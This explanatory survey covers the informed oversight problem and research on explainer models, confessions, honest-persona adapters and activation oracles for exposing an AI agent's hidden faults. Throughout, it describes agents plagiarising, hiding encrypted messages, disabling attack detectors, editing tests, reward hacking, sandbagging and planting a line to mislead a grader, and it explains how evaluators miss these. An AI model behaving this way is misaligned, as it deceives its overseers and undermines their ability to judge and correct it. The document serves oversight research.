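# Training a separate explainer model to help humans judge an AI agent's actions

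## Why a human often cannot judge an action by looking at it

Some AI systems learn from scores that people give to their actions. In AI safety research, informed oversight is the problem of how the person scoring an action can come to know everything the system knows about the action's quality. For example, the system may have copied an essay from a book the person has never read, or written a program with a security hole, while the person sees only a fluent essay or a program that runs. One proposed remedy is to train a second AI model, an explainer, to give the person such facts before they score the action.

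### Training by reward

The agent is the system whose actions are judged, and the evaluator is the person who scores those actions, or a model standing in for that person. In reinforcement learning, or training by reward, the agent acts, the evaluator returns a number, and an algorithm adjusts the agent's internal parameters so that high-scoring kinds of action become more likely. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, gives the example of a system trained to write stories that a human will score highly. It points out that this training produces good stories only if the human understands the system's work well enough to score it correctly. The same is true of a system that drafts plans for curing cancer.

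Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the problem its standard form in a March 2016 blog post, *The informed oversight problem*. An agent A receives an input x and produces an output y. An evaluator B looks at both and returns a reward B(x, y), but people care about the true value, U(x, y). Training searches for a policy, meaning a rule that turns inputs into outputs, with a high B. The goal is a policy that maximizes U(x, A(x)) "to the best of A's ability". The agent should therefore use whatever it can tell about the true value to choose its output, but it isn't expected to produce better outputs than it can.

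jessicat (2016) writes in *Informed oversight*, an entry on the online encyclopedia Arbital, that a gap between B and U is harmless provided that B is an "efficient" estimate of U relative to A, meaning that the agent cannot predict whether the evaluator's score for a given action is too high or too low. The action with the highest expected score is then also, as far as the agent can tell, the action with the highest expected value.

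An evaluator can be right on average and still fail this condition. Suppose half of all polished essays are original and worth 10, and the other half are copies and worth 0. An evaluator who cannot tell them apart gives each a 5, which is accurate on average. But the agent knows which kind it has produced, so it can predict every error. Copying is less work than writing and earns the same 5, so the agent has an incentive to copy. As copies become more common, the evaluator's best estimate for any polished essay falls towards 0, even if the essay is original.

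*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes this problem, informed oversight, from scalable oversight, which is about making do with little human feedback when feedback is hard to get. The paper notes that informed oversight stays hard even when feedback is easy to get, because the system is complex and may be deceptive. Evaluators who are looking at the wrong evidence do not judge actions better by spending more hours scoring them.

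### Actions that are easier to take than to detect

Christiano's plagiarism example is meant to show that an evaluator can fail to catch cheating by an agent less clever than itself. The agent has to write an original critical analysis of some topic, with a library as its source material. The library is so large that the evaluator can read only a small part of it before giving a score. The agent needs very little intelligence to find a good analysis in the library and copy it, and even an evaluator who is a brilliant critic may not know where to find the original.

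Taylor and colleagues give a similar example of a system that writes novels. The system copies an existing novel and alters it with a simple rewriting scheme that defeats a text search. Anyone who compared the two books would notice the copying at once, so the evaluator is able to judge the novel and lacks only the title of the original. MIRI explains that plagiarism is harder to detect than to commit because a plagiarist needs only one source, while a detector often has to search a much larger pool of texts.

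This is no longer hypothetical. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) gave 13 experts 50 research documents written by language models. Earlier studies had asked experts to judge how novel and feasible such ideas were, but this one asked them to look for existing work that the documents resembled. The 13 experts judged 12 of the 50 documents (24%) to be either paraphrases whose methods matched an earlier paper step for step or significant borrowings from earlier work, and the earlier papers' authors confirmed the matches. None of these documents credited its source. Automated plagiarism detectors also did poorly, including in controlled tests where the researchers had a model plagiarize on purpose. The study shows that a plagiarized proposal can look new to a reader who has no reason to search for its source. The sample is small, and the result does not establish that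 the models "knew" they were copying in any useful sense. The 24% figure may be an undercount, since experts can only report the sources they find.

In later writing, Christiano gives an example with higher stakes. Someone wants an agent to protect a computer from attackers, and gives it a high reward whenever it looks as though no attack took place. Training then favours whichever actions lead the person to conclude "I wasn't attacked". The agent can achieve this by stopping attacks or by disabling the mechanisms that would have revealed them. Recording everything the agent does and sees does not solve the problem, because a human can learn almost nothing from a stream of bits crossing a network interface, and a harmless-looking sequence may be the one that does the damage. Christiano makes the same argument about an agent that is supposed to acquire resources for its owner, which can instead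 convince the owner that the resources are there.

In the plagiarism case, the evaluator could in principle find the missing fact in a library. Here, the agent has an incentive to destroy the evidence and can interfere with the instruments the evaluator relies on. Waiting for the outcome therefore leaves the evaluator no better off than scoring the action in advance.

Evaluators can also be at a disadvantage because the agent has seen something they cannot inspect. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) describes a chief executive with no technical training who supervises a coding agent. The agent proposes to rewrite the company's login module. When it reads the code, it finds that the rewrite would expose a race condition, a bug that appears only when two operations run in a certain order. The executive cannot read the code and sees only how often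 logins fail and how many users complain.

The amount of material to review makes these problems worse. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), users of present-day agents have to work through long records of intermediate steps, which pile up faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. The records can also be wrong, for instance when an agent misreports what a software tool returned. And when an agent produces a long text or program, there is often no single correct answer to compare it with.

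### A toy model with a lookup oracle

Christiano reduced the difficulty to a simple model to show that it does not depend on the vagueness of words like "original". The agent and the evaluator can both query an oracle, a lookup table that returns the entry for a given string of bits. The work each side does is measured by the number of lookups its reasoning takes. The table represents the library, and cheating means taking an answer from it.

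With an input x of only two bits, the agent can cheat with a single query. The evaluator sees the finished output but doesn't know which string the agent looked up, so they have to try up to 65,536 (2^16) candidates one by one.

If exactly one string leads to the copied output, an evaluator trying the candidates in random order finds it after about 32,768 queries on average. To confirm that an output was not copied, the evaluator has to try all 65,536. An evaluator that can make 1,000 queries for the agent's one catches a given cheat only about 1.5% of the time, so being smarter than the agent, in the sense of being able to do far more computation, helps very little. Each further bit in the secret string doubles the number of candidates, while the agent still needs only one query.

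The model also shows how little information is missing. If anyone tells the evaluator the 16-bit string, one lookup settles the question.

One reply to Christiano's model is that a low rate of detection can still deter if the punishment is large enough. William Saunders developed this reply in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*. The evaluator picks a check that has some chance, however small, of exposing a forbidden action, such as comparing the essay with a few randomly chosen books. If the check succeeds, the agent receives a negative reward inversely proportional to the chance of success. Any action the agent knows to be forbidden then has an expected reward below zero.

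In the two-bit case, an evaluator who tries one random string per output catches a cheat once in 65,536 times. If undetected cheating earns 1 point, a penalty of more than 65,535 points should in theory deter it. But an agent that learns by trial and error could cheat 10,000 times in training and still have about an 86% chance of never being penalized, in which case it would not learn to stop. Saunders' proposal therefore assumes that the agent correctly understands its reward scheme.

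Saunders also points out that large fines distort the choices of honest agents. An agent that has not read the whole library cannot rule out that its essay happens to resemble some book. It will therefore prefer to analyse an obscure blog post over a Shakespeare play, even when the Shakespeare analysis would be worth more, because there are many more books about Shakespeare that its essay could accidentally resemble. It also gains by choosing actions whose faults, if any, are hardest to find. Saunders suggests corrections that use the probability of detection, but concedes that this probability is not easy to work out.

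### Arguments for an action and arguments against it

If a single fact would often settle how to judge an action, the human could ask the agent for it. How well this works depends on whether the fact counts for or against the action, as two examples from Arbital's *Informed oversight* show.

In one of them, the agent fills in part of a Sudoku grid that has many solutions. The true value is high if at least one complete solution contains this part. The agent has found a solution and copied out a piece of it. The evaluator is better at Sudoku than the agent and can produce its own solutions, but most of them do not match the agent's piece, so they do not show whether that piece belongs to a valid solution. The agent can show that it does by providing the rest of its solution, which takes a minute to check. An evaluator can announce that it will give no credit to partial grids submitted without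 a full one, and an agent that has found a full solution loses nothing under this rule.

In the other example, the agent produces pictures of cats, and a picture's true value is high if it contains no hidden message. Taylor and colleagues explain that the agent could write a message to a third party into the image's lowest-order bits, which don't visibly affect the colours and would be random in an ordinary picture. The agent encrypts the message with the third party's public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only the third party can decrypt. The encrypted message looks like random noise to everybody else. The evaluator therefore has to give all cat pictures the same score, and any score it picks either rewards hidden messages or fails to reward their absence.

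An agent that hid a message could prove it by revealing the text and repeating the encryption in front of the evaluator, but an agent that hid nothing has nothing to show. An unsigned comment under the Arbital entry points out that a short proof can establish that the action is good in the Sudoku case, while the only short proof that can exist in the hidden-message case is a proof that the action is bad.

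The entry also gives a cleaner version of each example using a one-way function such as SHA-256, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to run backwards. In the version that resembles the Sudoku, the agent should output a string that the function produces from some input beginning with 111. The agent can prove it has done this by revealing the input, which the evaluator can check with one computation. In the version that resembles the cat pictures, the agent should output a string that the function does *not* produce from any short input beginning with 111. An agent that broke this rule could show that by revealing the input, but an agent that picked its string at random has no comparable evidence that it complied.

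Plagiarism is in the same category as the cat pictures and Christiano's lookup table. The copied book proves the plagiarism, but no document of similar length proves that an essay resembles nothing in the library. The agent holds the evidence, and an agent trained to earn a high score gains from showing that its Sudoku solution is correct but loses from revealing the book it copied. A human can't learn anything from its silence about plagiarism, because an honest author and a plagiarist both hand in an essay without a confession, whereas a missing Sudoku solution is already grounds for suspicion.

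An evaluator can sometimes get around this by changing the task so that good behaviour leaves proof, for example by requiring the agent to draw its random bits with a procedure that anyone can verify. The Arbital entry says it is doubtful that this would carry over to problems much different from the one it was built for, and it is hard to imagine a verifiable procedure for having original thoughts. The comment under the entry points out that most real actions have considerations on both sides. The proposal to train a separate explainer model starts from the question of how to draw out the negative ones.

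### Refusing what the evaluator does not understand

Wei Dai, a cryptographer and frequent critic of alignment proposals, asked Christiano in an online discussion why this was necessary. He suggested that the evaluator could give a low score to any action whose rationale it couldn't follow. This might limit the agent to the evaluator's own level, but Christiano's wider plan already included ways to make the evaluator more capable over time. If low scores alone were too blunt, the agent could attach an explanation to each action for the evaluator to use as a hint.

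Christiano objects that refusing every action humans don't understand would sacrifice performance. Some actions reliably have good results even though it is very hard to find out why, and he suspects that a good deal of effective human behaviour is like this. A more capable evaluator may not solve the problem, because by the time it understands today's puzzling actions, a stronger agent will have found others. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, he imagines an AI that proposes building a particle accelerator a certain way and justifies this with an inscrutable argument about physics. Refusing means "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do". Developers who accept that loss would also have to compete with others who allow such actions.

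Dai answered that an evaluator who sees that an action works can approve it on its record without knowing why it works. Christiano replied that accepting "well it worked, didn't it?" as an argument brings back the original problem, since the agent may know why the action was bad even though it looked good. The computer-defence case has this problem, because the agent there learned to produce a clean record. Christiano also doubted that "only accept what you understand" is a usable rule. Any real action has many consequences and the evaluator foresees only some of them, so actions can't be neatly divided into those the evaluator understands and those they don't.

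Dai then argued, fairly it seems, that people who decide things for themselves also rely on what has worked before. Someone with an imperfect detector of network attacks might try several defences, find one that only stops the detector from noticing attacks, and then use it everywhere. So part of the risk comes from learning from results, whether a person or an AI does it. Training by reward adds to this risk because it searches an enormous number of possible behaviours and keeps whatever scores well, which makes finding such a defence much more likely.

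Christiano saw two obstacles to asking the agent to explain itself. First, the evaluator sometimes needs a hint about why an action is *bad*, and an agent trained to get approval has no incentive to give one. A rival model could argue against the action, as in the proposal known as debate, but whether debate works is an open question. Second, an agent can learn things from complicated regularities in its training data that a hint may not be enough to convey. Training adjusts the agent's parameters over a vast number of examples until it can predict which actions succeed. There may be no fact behind a prediction that the agent could show the evaluator, comparable to the book a plagiarist copied from.

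Dai suggested letting the evaluator see the training data too, so that both sides would start from the same evidence. Christiano agreed that this helps, and took it as a reason to think informed oversight is not plainly impossible. But the agent learned from the data through a long optimization process, and an evaluator who reads the same data may not notice everything that process found. Christiano wants the evaluator to know everything the agent knows, and access to the same data does not ensure that. His later work develops this standard under the name "universality."

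## Choosing who writes the explanation

For an evaluator to know everything the agent knows about an action, someone has to extract that knowledge and put it into a usable form. In a 2016 post on informed oversight, Christiano considered three candidates: the evaluator, a second model, and the agent itself, which designers could reward in two ways. He found none of these arrangements satisfactory.

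### Reading the agent's computation

The most direct option is to show the evaluator how the agent arrived at its output. This would solve the lookup puzzle, because a record of the agent's queries would include the string it used to cheat. But the toy agent's reasoning is just a list of lookups, whereas a neural network's reasoning consists of unlabeled numbers, and a human can't tell from those numbers which book an essay came from. The Arbital entry objects that the evaluator would have to understand something about the agent's "mental architecture", and calls for a more generic method that assumes little about it.

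A second model, C, could instead write an explanation z of the agent's output y on input x. Its reward is the informativeness score Info(x, y, z), which measures how much the evaluator learns from z about the true value of y. (This is hard to measure when nobody knows the true value, and researchers have since tried several reward schemes.) C did not choose the action, so its reward does not fall when the evaluator gives the action a lower score. If the agent plagiarized an essay, C can earn reward by reporting the plagiarism.

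However, C may be unable to find the book the agent copied, even if it is rewarded for naming it. The agent knows which book it used because it did the copying, but C sees only the finished essay. If C can't interpret the agent's internals any better than the evaluator can, it has to search the library just as the evaluator would.

### Rewarding the agent for explaining itself

The agent does not have to search, so Christiano considered having it write the explanation along with the action. The evaluator reads both before scoring, and training maximizes B + λ·Info, where B is the evaluator's score for the action, Info measures informativeness, and λ is a weight the designers choose. At λ = 0.5, one point of informativeness counts as much as half a point of score.

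This causes trouble whenever a good explanation would lower the score. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, describes two things the agent may then do. It may choose actions that seem good and withhold the explanation, or choose actions that it can explain well but that are not necessarily good. Which of these pays better depends on λ, as some made-up numbers for the essay-writing agent illustrate:

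| What the agent does | B | Info | Total at λ = 0.2 | Total at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes original work | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Borrows and hides the sources | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Borrows and lists the sources | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.3 |

At λ = 0.2, the agent does best by borrowing without saying so, and at λ = 1 by borrowing and listing its sources. The switch comes at λ = 0.6, where 0.3 + λ equals 0.9. Original work is never the best choice, because hidden borrowing beats it by 0.1 at every value of λ, so adjusting λ only changes whether the agent discloses its plagiarism.

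A high λ gives the agent a reason to copy a book just so it can report having done so. The comment under the Arbital entry describes the same effect, in which an agent that picks the action and is also rewarded for information will pick "info-rich" actions.

The result depends on giving original work an Info of 0. If an honest account of original work had an Info of 0.5 instead, the scheme would succeed at λ = 0.5, with original work totaling 1.05, hidden borrowing 0.9 and disclosed borrowing 0.8. But 0 is a reasonable assumption for essays, since an honest author has nothing to show. The scheme should do better on tasks like the Sudoku, where good work comes with a proof.

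Saunders also designed a small experiment that would let researchers watch an agent choose how honest to be. In *Proposal for an Implementable Toy Model of Informed Oversight*, an agent rewrites a batch of data so that nobody can recover one sensitive fact, such as a person's age. The evaluator receives the rewritten data, along with the correct answers for half of it, and tries to predict the fact for the other half. The agent gets a higher reward when these predictions are worse. It also has the conflicting goal of hiding the fact in the data in a form that it can read back with a decoder it trains itself.

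A copy of that decoder is an excellent explanation because the evaluator can run it and see how much information got through. The agent chooses how much random noise to add to the copy before handing it over, so the noise level measures how much the agent is holding back. Saunders expected the agent to look for encodings that it can read easily but the evaluator cannot. The post proposes the experiment but reports no results.

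### Separate rewards for the action and the explanation

The agent in the table trades its score against its informativeness because both count towards a single total. Christiano's remaining option removes this tradeoff by training the agent's choice of action to maximize only B and its explanation to maximize only Info.

With the numbers above, this seems to work as long as the explaining part of the agent can identify the sources. It earns 1 for listing them, so it does. Borrowed work then scores 0.3 and original work scores 0.8, so the acting part learns to write original work. But if the explaining part misses a source, the borrowed essay earns 0.9 again. Training on B therefore favours kinds of borrowing that the explaining part cannot report. Since both parts belong to one network, training could also favour ways of handling the borrowed text that deprive the explaining part, and so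 the evaluator, of the information needed to identify the sources.

Taylor and colleagues took up Christiano's suggestion in their 2016 research agenda. Their system outputs an action and a report, and the report should be as informative as possible even when this prevents the action from scoring well. They describe a mixed objective of producing an action that the evaluator rates highly given the reporting mechanism and a report that the evaluator rates as informative given the action. How to train a system on this objective is one of two problems they leave open.

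The other question is what form the report r should take. For a story, r could be a list of the literary works it refers to or copies from. Such a list would expose plagiarism, but not a message hidden in a picture. The designers could add a field for hidden messages, but Taylor and colleagues ask what happens when the system can also commit "some third offence that we did not consider". A report limited to the offences its designers foresaw would miss it. Taylor and colleagues do not know which space of possible reports would be open-ended enough.

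### Rewarding only new information

In May 2017, Saunders proposed a way to keep explanations from putting the agent at a disadvantage. The evaluator scores each action *before* reading its explanation, but uses everything learned from earlier explanations. Info then rewards only what the evaluator did not already know and could not have worked out.

With the same illustrative numbers and λ = 1, the first time the agent borrows from a book and lists its sources, the evaluator gives the essay 0.9 because it has not yet read the list. The list is new information and adds another 1, for a total of 1.9. When the agent tries the same thing again, the evaluator recognizes the trick and gives 0.3, and the explanation adds nothing because it is no longer new. Original work, which scores 0.8, is now the better choice. The agent therefore gains from exposing each deception only the first time.

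Saunders' scheme treats every action as a separate episode, so the agent has no incentive to do worse now in order to do better later. Without this, an agent that planned ahead could choose to hide its borrowing. Hiding it would earn 0.9 on every essay, while confessing would earn 1.9 once and 0.8 from then on, so hiding would give the higher total from the twelfth essay onwards.

The evaluator also has to learn something general from each explanation. If the evaluator learns only that one essay was copied from one book, the agent can copy a different book next time and get 1.9 again. Saunders suggests that the evaluator could watch more closely for the whole class of deceptive strategies, or examine a trace of the agent's computation for signs of them.

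Saunders lists three caveats. First, the agent is harder to train, because it earns a high reward for each type of explanation only once and its explanations may have to be better than before to generalize. Second, there may be a period when the agent can carry out a deception but cannot yet explain it well enough, and nobody can detect its misalignment during that time. Saunders hopes that the agent would become aligned in the long run if it could eventually explain every deception. Third, the scheme doesn't help with deceptions that have no generalizable explanation. The encrypted messages in cat pictures come close to this, since knowing the trick doesn't help an evaluator spot them.

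### What agents report without special training

AI agents today usually describe their work when they finish a task, so researchers can check how much these descriptions reveal. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave agents coding tasks made impossible by a bad test that conflicted with the rest of the assignment. An agent could report the conflict or cheat, either by editing the test file against instructions or by rewriting its solution to pass the bad test. Two AI judges assessed whether the agents that cheated had clearly explained the conflict.

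The models varied widely in how often they disclosed the problem. Kimi K3 explained the conflict in 70 of the 83 runs in which it cheated, GPT-5.6 Sol in 19 of 103, and Gemini 3.6 Flash in none of 120. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 runs, and reported the bad test in 238 of them. If a report mentions no problem, an evaluator can therefore conclude very little without knowing how often that model discloses problems.

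An agent's report may include the crucial fact without presenting it as a fault. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and examined 681 runs in which agents engaged in reward hacking, meaning they earned a high score in a way the designers did not intend. In 291 of these runs (42.7%), according to an AI classifier, the agent identified the shortcut but described it as a successful strategy. An expert might notice the problem, but an evaluator who relies on the agent's description would probably reward the strategy. Constantin (2026), in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*, reported that OpenAI had disclosed six cases of its models hiding mistakes and making up data.

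### Confessions

OpenAI had already tried training a model to report on itself. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a second output, called a confession, after its main answer when the developer instructs it to. In the confession, the model lists all the explicit and implicit instructions that its answer should have followed, analyses whether the answer followed each one, and reports any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, by checking how complete and accurate these parts are. That score never affects the reward for the main answer.

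OpenAI's design resembles Christiano's idea of rewarding the action and the explanation separately, but the explanation doesn't affect the action's score. In Christiano's design, the evaluator reads the explanation before scoring the action, so an honest explanation can reduce the reward for the acting part of the agent. In OpenAI's, a model that cheats keeps whatever reward it earned by cheating and earns more by admitting it. This gives the model no incentive to hide the cheating in its confession, and no new incentive to stop cheating. In the essay example, secret borrowing would still earn 0.9 and original work 0.8. OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing it.

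According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, punishing a model for what it confesses could ruin the confession method, because such training favours both honest models that behave well and dishonest models that misbehave. The newsletter reports that the researchers trained confessions 25% of the time and used different training examples for confessions and for ordinary tasks.

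OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the probability that the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess was 4.4%. Read literally, this is a share of all answers, including those in which the model did nothing wrong, so the share of violations that went unconfessed would be higher. OpenAI found that most of the unconfessed violations came from genuine confusion, for example when the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realize it had made a mistake.

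Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that a model that learns to fool the judge of its answers need not learn to fool the judge of its confessions, because honesty is usually the easiest way to earn the confession reward. Suppose a coding problem is so hard that the model has a 10% chance of solving it and a 50% chance of tricking the judge. Cheating then earns more reward on average. Even if the model could also trick the confession judge 50% of the time, admitting the cheat would earn more than hiding it as long as the judge accepts a true admission more than 50% of the time. That should be easy, because the model has a reason to show how it cheated, and the judge then has to verify only one specific fault instead of searching the whole answer.

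An experiment with a deliberately weak judge supports this argument. The researchers asked the model for texts such as a letter from a famous chef, with sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words. As training continued, the judge became worse at spotting answers that broke the rules. The same judge also graded the confessions, yet these became more honest, and the model eventually confessed in nearly 100% of the cases where it had broken the rules.

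That is encouraging, but a wrong word count is very easy to verify once someone points it out. The result might be different for a subtler deception. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that the judge notices an omitted offence only 2 times in 1,000 but fails to understand a true account of it 4 times in 100. Leaving the offence out then succeeds 99.8% of the time and confessing succeeds 96% of the time, so training favours leaving it out. The model could still confess to some minor faults and appear candid. A judge checking the claim "there is nothing else to report" faces the same long search as an evaluator checking that an essay is original.

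Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved version of the training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because it already mostly claimed good behaviour or did not mention the bad behaviour. When the model had behaved badly, training made it much more likely to say that it had failed an objective because of that behaviour, instead of saying it was unsure.

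The results seemed to get worse on one test, which measured sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The model read that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. In most of the missed cases, it admitted submitting wrong answers but did not explicitly say it did so to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline. But the motive is important to an evaluator, because a model that answers incorrectly on purpose needs a very different response from one that cannot answer correctly.

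Barak and colleagues also compared confessions with chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. They gave a monitoring model the confession, the chain of thought, or both. In many cases the monitor did worse with confessions than with the chain of thought, although in some cases confessions improved its results. Many of the tests checked whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, which is not really what confessions are for. But Barak and colleagues also see the rigid format of confessions as a limitation, because a model may honestly answer the questions people ask and never mention something they "did not know to ask for". This is the problem of the unforeseen third offence, which Taylor and colleagues had raised nine years earlier and which still applied to a working system.

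Models can also confess to things they have not done. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models about undesirable traits that nobody had trained into them. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct claimed to have four of these traits, including inventing citations and promoting itself, 17.5% to 20% of the time when asked about them. Two Qwen models did so 0% to 2.5% of the time. Some of Llama's admissions may be true, since language models can invent citations without being trained to. Still, an evaluator who accepted every confession would sometimes punish good work, so the confession reward has to count accuracy as well as the number of faults admitted.

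### A reviewer that shares the agent's knowledge

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) tried a compromise between a self-reporting agent and a separate explainer. They trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra parameters that can be switched on and off. The agent answers with the adapter off. The researchers then switch it on, and the same network, now with an "honest persona", reviews the answer and then gives a verdict of pass or fail. The agent never sees the review. Training the adapter cannot make the agent's work worse, because the adapter is off while the agent works. This is an advantage over confession training, which changes parameters the model also uses for its ordinary work and could in theory make that work worse.

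Dietz and colleagues tested this on a version of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to exploit fictional biases in its reward system and to deny doing so. For example, the model had learned that it would score better by mentioning the populations of countries in parentheses. A reader could not tell from the answer alone that this was an attempt to earn reward. Without the adapter, the model admitted to none of its exploits. With it, the model flagged 96.6% of the answers that contained an exploit and correctly passed 95.3% of the clean answers.

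The researchers also gave the answers to an ordinary Llama-3.3-70B, which did not know about the biases. It caught only 46.1% of the exploits, which suggests that an explainer benefits greatly from sharing the agent's knowledge. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the ordinary model had not been trained to review answers. But the trained explainer's reviews often named the specific fictional bias, which it could not have learned from its review training because the training examples did not contain these biases.

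Most of the quantitative evidence comes from this one model, and the researchers trained each configuration only once. An automated attacker that directly targeted the honest persona needed about four attempts on average to get harmful content past the review. Adding one sentence to the review instructions protected a Qwen model against 50 attempts, but it did not protect a Gemma model.

The method was also very bad at detecting made-up statistics unless the training examples included them. Dietz and colleagues suspect that a model can fabricate a number without representing it internally as false. If so, the agent has no hidden knowledge for the reviewer to use, and the evaluator needs someone who can check the number against an outside source.

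## What the explainer can see and how much it must extract

How much an explainer can tell people depends on how much of the agent's work it can see. Published designs use four kinds of material: the finished action, a record of the agent's steps and the documents it opened, the reasoning it wrote while working, and its activations, which are the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes an input.

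### From the action to the activations

A test of Claude Opus 4.6 illustrates the differences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how testers asked the model to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a code tool. The answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately.

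Someone who sees only the model's answer, 491, will find nothing wrong, because it is correct. The record of steps shows that the answer differs from the tool's result, but not why. The model may have distrusted the tool, ignored it, or set out to deceive the user. A reading of the model's activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that figure. References to deception appeared only as the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to mislead anyone. A separate technique, which traces how internal features influence an output, also indicated that the model had computed the answer in advance.

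Sometimes the action alone is enough to find a fault. During training, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a script after being told not to, and added the line "No_macro_used=True". Anyone who reads the whole script can find the macro. Descriptions of the model's activations suggested a possible motive that it had not written down. They referred to a grader and described the line as a trick to mislead it.

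If an agent writes a plagiarized essay, a record of the books it opened would narrow the explainer's search for the source to a few titles. But the record won't include the source if the agent reproduced a text it learned during training, because it didn't open a book to do so.

A model's written reasoning is easy to read but can leave out the fact that decided the answer. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which models changed their answers because of a hint but never mentioned the hint in their reasoning.

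Activations also reflect things the model never writes. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs in Claude's activations that it recognized it was being tested for 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding ability, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. The method generates about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) to describe the activation at a single token, so covering a transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore sampled 50 tokens from each response. In one test, where the model could blackmail an engineer, this sampling found awareness of being tested less often than the written reasoning did, so an explainer with access to the activations can still miss something the agent has openly written.

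### The asymmetry objection

Christiano argued in 2016 that a second model might struggle to make good use of the agent's internal representations, because training shapes them to serve the agent's own task and not to be readable by another model. The agent may represent "this paragraph comes from that book" in any numerical form that works for that task, so the explainer has to learn how to interpret that form.

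Li and colleagues tested a close version of this objection. They trained explainers to describe what kinds of text activate a given direction (a particular pattern of activations) in Llama-3.1-8B, using descriptions from existing interpretability tools as the training signal. The explainers were copies of Llama-3.1-8B, close relatives of it, or unrelated or larger models.

| Explainer | Match with reference descriptions | Score on full activations |
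|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (a copy) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B (a close relative) | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B with an aligned input layer | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

An AI judge gave the scores in the middle column. For the last column, another model used each description to predict how strongly the network would respond to each word of a text. The score is 100 times the correlation between the predicted and real responses. This was a harder test because the explainers had trained only on isolated features but had to describe whole activations.

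The results support the premise of the objection. The 70B model is almost nine times as large as the network it was explaining, yet it scored worst on full activations. Its score rose from 12.6 to 33.8 when the researchers first trained its input layer to translate the smaller model's activations into its own format, which suggests that the difficulty was largely the unfamiliar format. But the results also suggest that making the explainer from a copy of the agent could get around the objection. Even the untrained copy, given five attempts at each description, did better on full activations than the trained explainers made from other models.

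A copy still needs training to explain itself well. In another test, Li and colleagues added hints such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and trained explainers to predict how Qwen3-8B would answer without the hint. A trained copy of Qwen was exactly right 83.4% of the time, a trained Llama 58.1%, and an untrained Qwen 8.9%. The untrained Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change the answer in only 8.6% of cases, when it actually did in about half.

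An explainer may need little training. In *Self-Interpretable Concept Representations*, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues left a model's parameters unchanged and trained only an adapter with one more parameter than an activation has numbers. This was enough for the model to describe its own internal concepts reliably. A network therefore seems to already have much of the ability needed to interpret its own activations.

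### Asking questions about activations

Li and colleagues' explainers answered narrow questions, whereas Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of a target model to answer any question about its activations. They took activations from the target model, rescaled them, and added them at placeholder positions in the oracle's prompt, followed by a question in ordinary English. They trained the oracle on about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about instructions hidden earlier in a conversation, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and many required predicting the words just before or after the activations.

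The researchers then tried the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one test, 20 models each gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier technique for reading internals. When the secret was an encoded instruction in the prompt, the oracle succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 52%. The best method that ignores internals had the model continue a sentence such as "The secret is...". The oracle matched or beat that method on two of the three secret-keeping tests and did worse on the third.

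The oracles had trained only on the original models but could read versions that had since learned something new. This is encouraging for oversight during training, when the agent keeps changing. But the oracles often guessed wrong, and nobody had trained them to express uncertainty.

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) reports much worse results with ordinary models. Almost half of the answers were too vague to be useful, and others were made up. When an oracle was asked what a model was considering while it worked on seating plates around a table, it answered that the model was arranging the letters of "BANANA". In another experiment, an oracle's answers were as good or better without any activations, because it could answer from facts it had already learned.

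In their clearest test, Jakkli and colleagues separated the target model's internal state from the words it was processing. One version of a problem gave the length and width of a swimming pool, and the other gave only the area, so the model lacked information it needed. They inserted the same neutral words into both solutions and showed the oracle only the activations at those words. If the oracle was reading the model's state, its answers should have differed between the two versions. It gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases and never identified what was missing. They suspect that oracles often reconstruct the nearby text and answer from that, in which case the evaluator could learn as much by reading the text.

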